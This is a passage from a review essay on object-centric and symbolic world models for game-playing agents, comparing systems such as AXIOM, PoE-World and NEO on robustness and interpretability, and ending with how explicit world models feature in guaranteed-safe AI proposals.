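The difference is much smaller in the driving game, where both agents did slightly worse after each change. The two grid games are less useful for comparing robustness because the DQN hardly learned them. In one of them, the category agent had to collect food spread over 30 columns, but the hand-designed description that made it robust to colour let it see only four columns to each side. Jaiswal and Srivastava tried a wider view, but the number of possible states became too large for the agent to learn well.

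### Changes that allow further learning

AXIOM's test is different because the agent keeps learning after the colour or shape of every object changes at 5,000 steps. In Explode, AXIOM coped well with new shapes because it still assigned the objects to the right types. New colours made it create new types and relearn their motion, so its performance dropped slightly before recovering.

The researchers could avoid much of this drop by telling AXIOM in advance that colours might change. It then identified objects by shape alone and linked the recoloured ones to their old types. A person can correct a readable model in this way, but only if they know which property will change. This correction would not work if two types differed only in colour.

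In the altered games, PoE-World started with its programs from the original game and could keep learning for up to 3,000 steps. Its Pong score fell by only 1.3 points with three balls and three opponents, and it still reached the key on the new map in Montezuma's Revenge. Its programs refer to kinds of objects, so they can apply unchanged to a second ball or an extra ladder. PPO appears to have been trained directly on the altered games. If so, its scores there don't show how well an agent trained on the original games would transfer.

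Zhang and colleagues also simulated missed detections by the segmentation network in Boxing and Pong, randomly replacing OC-STORM's object vectors with zeros. They turned off the whole-image input so that the agent couldn't use it to compensate. Performance declined as the failures became more frequent, but the agent could still learn with some missing detections. The failures also happened during training, so the agent had a chance to adapt to them. A segmenter that became unreliable only after training could reduce performance more.

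### Whether built-in assumptions explain the gains

AXIOM's single-coloured slots and linear motions closely match the games its researchers designed, where objects follow continuous paths and interact occasionally. A sceptic could therefore argue that the researchers built into AXIOM some of the knowledge about the games that BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn from pixels.

AXIOM's scores with a hand-set interaction distance directly support this objection. With this one extra fact about each game, its score rose from −49 to −22 in Drive and from 180 to 234 in Explode. If one fact can make that much difference, the assumptions already in the model probably account for a good part of its lead.

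AXIOM's researchers hope that future systems will learn such assumptions from data. They reply that people also start with general expectations about objects, and that agents should be able to use them. They kept the images simple to focus on motion and control. VERSES adds that assumptions such as continuity are not specific to one task and apply in a large majority of environments.

This is a reasonable defence of using the assumptions, but it doesn't show how widely they apply. AXIOM used the same general design in all ten games, so the researchers didn't write a separate solution for each one. But ten games from one collection can share features that are less common elsewhere. Original Atari games with patterned backgrounds and multicoloured characters would be a better test, as would games in which objects pass through walls or affect each other from a distance.

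PoE-World was tested on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, which existed long before it, so there is less reason to suspect that its researchers designed the games to suit their method. Its hand-corrected object list is still a major advantage over agents that learn from images. Comparing it with WorldCoder helps separate this advantage from the learning method, because both systems use a language model to write programs about objects. PoE-World's better scores therefore suggest that many small programs work better than one large program, but not that programs work better than neural networks given the same object list. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that a neural network can also consist of separate parts.

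OC-STORM comes closer to isolating the effect of object information, because it adds that information to an existing agent and is tested on games that others designed. But part of the gain may come from the segmentation network's training data.

*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) tests a similar change without human labels. It starts with EfficientZeroV2, an agent that plans with a learned representation of the whole scene, and rebuilds the agent's world model around object slots. In two simulated robot tasks, touching a target object and lifting a block, the new agent did better than several other object-based agents but learned only about as well as the original.

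*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more successful system that also learns how relevant each object is to the current decision. It reports a higher average score across eight tasks than both object-based and whole-scene agents early in training. Only one of the tasks comes from a video game, a scenario based on the shooter Doom. The system also uses a different planner from the earlier one, so the improvement can't be attributed to the relevance scores alone.

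A fairer test of symbolic models would give a symbolic learner and a neural network the same object list, reward and amount of play. If the symbolic learner still did better, its rules would be the likely reason. If the difference disappeared, the advantage would have come mainly from the object list, and the reason to use a readable world model would have to be what people can learn from it and correct in it.

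## What can be inspected and how far it can be trusted

A person can check a symbolic world model part by part. Each part describes a different aspect of the game and has to be checked with a different comparison.

| What a person can read | Question it answers | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Object record | Where is the ball, and how fast is it moving? | Compare the record with this frame and the previous ones |
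| Class membership | Which objects should behave alike? | See whether the members change in the same way after the same event |
| Rule | What changes after a given event? | Find every frame with that event and look at the next frame |
| Predicted next state | Does the model get this frame right? | Compare the prediction with the frame that followed |
| Null-action prediction | What did the agent's action change? | Replay the same moment without the action |

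The null-action prediction is the hardest to check because a recording contains only what happened after the action the agent took. In a deterministic remake, a programmer can check it by restoring the saved state and letting a frame pass without a key press.

Cardone and colleagues' program also uses the object records to draw a picture for people. The DQN never receives this picture, so a correct picture confirms the records but not the row of numbers that the network uses to choose an action.

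### Tracing a wrong move in Pong

The example below is invented, but it uses a real faulty rule, the over-general one from Mongardi's and Ghisolfo's work in which any contact reverses the ball's vertical velocity. Suppose an agent plans with a model that contains this rule as well as the correct rules for horizontal bounces. (The Turin group intends to plan with its rules but doesn't do so yet.)

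At frame 90 the ball is at (30, 30) with velocity (−1, 1), so it is moving left and down towards the opponent's paddle. It will touch that paddle at (20, 40) in frame 100 and reach the agent's side at (50, 70) in frame 130. The agent's paddle is at height 40 and should move down, but the agent presses the up arrow. A person can work backwards from the key press:

| Stage | What the person finds | Conclusion |
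|---|---|---|
| Action | The saved plan expects to meet the ball at (50, 10) | The move fits the prediction |
| Predicted states | Frames 91 to 100 are right. For frame 101, the model predicts (21, 39), but the ball is at (21, 41) | The error starts just after the contact |
| Segmentation | The ball has a patch in the right place in both frames | No fault |
| Tracking | The ball is object 4 throughout, with the event "contact left" at frame 100 | No fault |
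| Class | Object 4 is in the ball's class | No fault |
| Rules | Contact left reverses the horizontal velocity, and any contact reverses the vertical velocity | The rule for any contact is wrong |

Together, the two rules send the predicted ball back along the path it came from. The person replaces the faulty rule with one for contact above the ball and one for contact below it. The model now predicts (21, 41) for frame 101 and (50, 70) for frame 130, so the agent would move down.

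The person should then rerun the model on earlier frames, because a change that fixes one bounce can break another. Deleting the faulty rule would also have corrected frame 101, but the predicted ball would have gone through the floor.

The same key press could have had other causes. A missing patch would suggest a segmentation error, and a ball record containing part of another object's history would suggest a tracking error. If the model had correctly predicted the ball at (50, 70) and the agent had still moved up, the fault would be in how the agent chose its action. In the current Turin agent, that fault couldn't be traced further, because a DQN chooses the action and its weights don't show why.

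### Pong agents that followed the opponent

Researchers have found a real fault of this last kind by reading a policy. In Atari Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the two are nearly always at the same height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents can learn to position their own paddle based on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

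Suppose an agent stays level with the opponent, and the ball arrives at height 70. If the opponent has followed the ball, the agent is also at 70 and hits it. If the opponent stopped at height 40 after its return, the agent is at 40 and misses the ball by 30 pixels.

The researchers' end-to-end agent scored well, and heat maps of the important pixels suggested that it had sensible reasons for its actions. When they hid the opponent, the agent couldn't even catch the ball, but the test didn't show why. A SCoBot's decision tree uses named distances between objects, so a person can see that a decision depends on the opponent's paddle.

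Delfosse and colleagues then removed the distance to the opponent from the agent's inputs, so that it had to learn from the ball. They report that this change corrected the problem when they tested agents in two versions of Pong, one with an invisible opponent and one in which the opponent stops after returning the ball. The correction still required a person who knew that the opponent's position was only a stand-in for the ball's.

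A list of objects doesn't prevent this mistake. Dillies and colleagues point out that object-centric reasoning leaves the correlation between the opponent and the ball intact, and that methods for finding and correcting such correlations automatically are "still underexplored". They propose learning a causal world model instead. However, their own Pong model contains a related error, since it moves the opponent at the ball's speed.

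Researchers can also find the fault, reliance on the opponent, inside a neural network. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes a small Pong network with two hidden layers of 16 units. Its six inputs are the heights of the two paddles and the ball's position and velocity. A training penalty removed many connections, and the resulting sparse network made the reliance visible. This weakens the claim that only a readable policy can reveal such a fault, but the network was tiny and its inputs already had names. An agent that learns from pixels would be much harder to analyse this way.

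### What happens after a correction

Removing inputs can also make it easier to turn a network into rules. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) builds a SCoBot that finds objects with a neural network trained without labels, then converts its policy into if-then rules. The table shows average Pong scores with a two-layer policy network, using either all the relations between objects or a pruned list.

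| Policy | Source of the objects | All relations | Pruned relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | OCAtari | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Rules | OCAtari | 4.8 | 15.0 |
| Network | Learned detector | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Rules | Learned detector | −7.6 | 14.4 |

With the learned detector and all relations, the network won comfortably and the rules that were meant to copy it lost. Those rules would therefore have been a poor guide to the network's play. Pruning closed most of the gap in Pong. In Boxing, however, it lowered the rules' score with the learned detector from 51.8 to 37.8, so it may have removed something useful. Each score is an average of only five test games, but the largest differences are probably real.

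There is less evidence about repairing a world model. The Mind-Studio system of Dong and colleagues can collect a program's wrong predictions, add them to the written description of the game and ask a language model for a new program. The gains varied between language models and didn't justify the extra time, so the researchers left this step out of their planning experiments. The programs are readable and their errors are easy to measure, but that didn't make the repairs reliable.

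### Limits of reading

The Turin system still relies on neural networks to find the objects (a U-Net) and choose the actions (a DQN). Object detection can go wrong, as it did in Skiing when the detector used by Grandien and colleagues classified many trees as the player. A person can spot this immediately by comparing the records with the frame, but the records don't show why the network confused the trees with the player. The usual remedy is to retrain the detector and check again.

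Even with perfect perception, a readable rule can be false, like the rule that the ball disappears at the net in Pong. A false rule may look just like a true one, so a reader has to compare it with the game. This is practical for the few rules in a Turin class but much harder for PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge, which has more than 4,000 lines. At ten seconds per line, reading it once would take over 11 hours.

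A reader can't judge PoE-World's programs one at a time, because each program's effect depends on its weight relative to the others. A false program may therefore do no harm, and a true one may have no effect. Displaying only the programs that affect a given object in a given frame makes a single prediction easier to follow, but it doesn't help a person find errors in situations that haven't come up.

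Names can also mislead. People add labels such as "ball" to the Turin system's numbered classes. Its programmers chose the names of events such as "contact bottom" and wrote the code that detects them. A reader needs to know how close two objects must be to count as touching to know exactly what a rule about contact means.

Relations between objects are even more open to misunderstanding. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, show that "left of" needs a different meaning in each of three Atari games:

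- **Kangaroo:** the player is to the left of a ladder and on the same platform.
- **Seaquest:** the player is to the left of a diver, at any height.
- **Skiing:** the player is to the left of the midpoint between two flags.

A readable rule such as "go right if the player is left of the ladder" would be bad advice if the ladder were two platforms higher and the definition of "left of" ignored height. Programmers usually write these definitions by hand for each game. GRAIL learns them, starting from a language model's general description of each relation. Shindo and colleagues warn that training for reward alone often produces definitions that don't match their names, so GRAIL also rewards agreement with the language model's description. Giving this agreement too much weight can reduce the game score, but the names can become meaningless if it has too little.

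People can check a learned definition by plotting where it holds. In GRAIL's plots for Skiing, the areas where "left" and "right" hold stretch diagonally above each flag, because a skier has to steer before reaching the flag. The rule is readable, but a person who reads only its text would miss this diagonal shape.

It is also unclear how much these models help people in practice. Cardone and colleagues rate their symbolic agent's interpretability as "high" and that of a pixel DQN as "low", but report no user study or measure of explanation quality. Dong and colleagues measure how well their programs predict the player's position and how far a planner gets with them, but neither measure shows whether a reader understands the program. Researchers could test this by putting one false rule into a Pong model and measuring how often people find it and how long they take. A comparison group could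 look for the same error in frames generated by a latent world model.

### Programs made of unnamed symbols

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the South Korean university KAIST, introduced the Neural Theorizer, or NEO. NEO explains a change between two images with a short, explicit program, but the program is hard to read because its instructions are symbols that nobody has defined.

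In one test, an object moves on a 10 by 10 grid. NEO receives an image from before the movement and one from after it, but not the steps in between. An encoder turns the first image into a vector. One network then picks a symbol from a fixed list, based on the current vector and the second image, and another network changes the vector according to that symbol. These two steps repeat until the image decoded from the vector is close enough to the second image. The resulting sequence of symbols, such as 7, 7, 2, is the program.

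The meaning of a symbol such as 7 comes entirely from the network that carries it out, so a person has to run it on several images to find out what it means. If the object always moves one square to the left, "left" is a reasonable name for the symbol.

During training, NEO favours short programs by choosing the number of steps k with the smallest value of

λᵏ · ℓₖ,

where ℓₖ is the image error after k steps and λ sets the penalty for each extra step. Suppose the object moved left and then down, and λ is 1.1:

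| Steps | Image error | Error with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.330 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.025 |

The third step reduces the error slightly, but not enough to make up for the penalty, so NEO chooses two steps.

Too strong a penalty makes the symbols worse. In one experiment with a list of 36 symbols, raising λ to 1.2 lowered the score for how well the symbols matched the true basic moves from 1.00 to 0.21. NEO had started to use single symbols for combinations of moves. For sequences longer than those in training, the share of programs that still worked on a new image fell from 93% to 17%. Many systems in this field favour simple models, and this result shows that the shortest explanation isn't always the most readable or useful.

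With better settings, the symbols did represent reusable operations. When training included only a third of the possible combinations of moves, NEO's programs worked on new images 93% of the time for unseen combinations and 85% for longer sequences. A model that stored each whole change as one code scored 98% on familiar combinations but 0% on unseen combinations and longer sequences. Baek and colleagues could compare the symbols with the true moves because they had written the game. They acknowledge that the symbols are not guaranteed to match human concepts or real causes.

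*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek et al., 2026) tested NEO on a harder set of puzzles with coloured shapes and found that some symbols had inconsistent effects. Naming a symbol after a few trials is therefore risky, because one that a person had named "rotate" might do something else in the next image. In two-object scenes where a single step changed only one object, NEO made the right change to the wrong object in 25% of cases.

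In one of these cases, NEO changed the rightmost object when it should have changed the first one in reading order. Both choices fit the two examples it had received, so the examples couldn't reveal the mistake. The Turin system has the same problem when two bounces fit several rules.

The benchmark has eight levels, and a system needs 80% accuracy to pass each one. NEO reached level 2 in puzzles with one object and failed level 1 in puzzles with more. An agent that received the true operations passed all eight levels of the simplest version, which suggests discovering the operations is a large part of the difficulty. The Turin programmers avoid much of this difficulty by supplying ideas such as contact and velocity in advance. This also makes their rules easier to read, but the rules can only describe what those ideas cover.

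### Looking for objects inside a trained network

Researchers can also probe a trained network for information about objects. Lu (2025) tried this in *On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis at RWTH Aachen, using IRIS, which encodes each frame as 16 tokens. Lu trained IRIS on four Atari games, recorded 100 episodes of each and used OCAtari to get the objects' true locations. Lu wanted to find out which of the 16 token positions carry information about a given object.

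Lu's clustering method compares frames in which only one object differs, such as the player's paddle. It groups similar tokens into clusters (30 for Pong) and counts how often each place changes cluster. Places that change often should be relevant to that object.

In the other method, Lu trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the object's position from the 16 tokens. Lu then shuffled the tokens at one place between frames and measured how much the prediction error rose. If shuffling one place raised the error from 0.02 to 0.15 and shuffling another raised it only to 0.03, the first place would be much more important to the forest's predictions.

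| Game and object | Places found by clustering | Places found by the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, player's paddle | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 3, 7 |
| Pong, opponent's paddle | 4, 5, 8, 9, 12, 13 | 12 |
| Breakout, ball | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 8 |
| Chopper Command, player | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| Demon Attack, player | 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 11, 12 | 15 |

The Pong results make some sense if the places form a 4-by-4 grid numbered row by row from 0, because 3, 7, 11 and 15 are then the right-hand column, where the player's paddle moves. In the other three games, the two methods have no places in common. When Lu trained the forest only on the frames selected for the clustering method, its result for the player's paddle changed to place 1. Lu considers the clustering method less reliable, because it depends on several assumptions and on human judgement, but says the forest's results need more testing.

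Lu also changed single tokens and looked at the redrawn frames. In Breakout, one token affected both the paddle and the ball, and its effect depended on the other tokens. An object's position usually depended on several tokens, so a dictionary that gives each token one meaning, such as "ball on the left", would be wrong.

When Lu made codes entirely from tokens that never appeared in the recorded play, the decoder still drew plausible Breakout frames. The decoder evidently supplies much of a normal scene by itself, so a convincing picture from a latent world model is weak evidence that the code contains everything the picture shows.

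Probing worked better in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), where Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. Their probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activations. They then changed the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit it. This intervention shows that the network uses the information about the board, whereas a probe alone shows only that the information is present.

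Researchers can also improve a latent model without making it readable. For example, Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in regions such as the ball, which also improved the videos that three of the five designs generated from their own predictions. Testing a frozen model in this way shows that it makes errors, but not which part of the network causes them.

The main advantage of probing is that it works on strong agents in original games and needs no built-in assumptions about objects. Its main weakness is that it mostly finds what researchers look for, because they need labels for each property they test. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is missing. The Turin rules can be read without a probe, but they describe the game, not the agent. To explain why the DQN moved the paddle, a researcher would still have to probe the network or convert it into rules.

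### Explicit world models in safety proposals

Some AI safety researchers want explicit world models for a more demanding purpose, proving that an AI system will stay within set limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper ranks world models by how much assurance they provide, with a trained black-box simulator near the bottom and a model that human experts have fully audited much higher.

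A small version of this is possible in Pong. In the Turin rules, the ball moves 1 pixel up or down per frame, and a key press moves the paddle by 2. Let the specification be that the paddle's centre stays within 2 pixels of the ball's height. The controller presses down if the ball is lower than the paddle, up if it is higher, and nothing if they are level. If d is the ball's height minus the paddle's, the possible changes in one frame are:

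| d now | d in the next frame |
|---|---|
| −2 | −1 or 1 |
| −1 | 0 or 2 |
| 0 | −1 or 1 |
| 1 | −2 or 0 |
| 2 | −1 or 1 |

Every value on the right is between −2 and 2, so a paddle that starts within 2 pixels of the ball's height always stays within that distance. This holds for every possible rally in the model, which no number of test games could establish.

The proof depends on the ball's speed. If the real ball can move 3 pixels up or down per frame, the paddle falls another pixel behind in each frame, and after 30 frames it is more than 30 pixels away. The proof is still correct for the model but no longer applies to the game. Because the model is readable, a person can see the assumption about speed and check it. A monitor could also compare each prediction with the next frame and raise an alarm when they differ, as Cardone and colleagues suggest for their rules. An alarm after the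 first error is good enough in Pong, but it could be too late for a system whose first error does serious harm.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a related design called Scientist AI, which would generate theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions, while tracking how uncertain the theories are. The Turin tracker also maintains competing explanations, and it waits for a grace period before deleting those that fall behind, in case new evidence supports them. A safety system might need a much longer grace period if acting on the wrong explanation could be dangerous.

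The results from simple games support part of these proposals by showing that a program can learn, from a short video, a model explicit enough for a person to correct and a verifier to use. They provide little evidence on whether this is possible in settings where important causes are hidden, people react to the system and new kinds of objects appear. Cardone and colleagues warn that cluttered scenes and a growing number of hypotheses could already be too much for their system.

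Games also make the safety specification unusually easy to write. For example, "the paddle stays near the ball" refers to two numbers that the model already contains. A specification such as "the system does not harm anyone" would require a model that represents people and harm, which rules about positions and velocities don't come close to doing.

The errors in these small models also suggest how hard it would be to fully audit a large one. The Turin model of Pong has only seven objects and three classes, yet its printed rules move both paddles when the player presses a key and always start the ball in the same direction. A reader can find both errors in a few minutes because the whole model fits on a page. Similar errors would be much harder to find in a model large enough to describe a power grid or a hospital, and a proof based on that model would inherit them.
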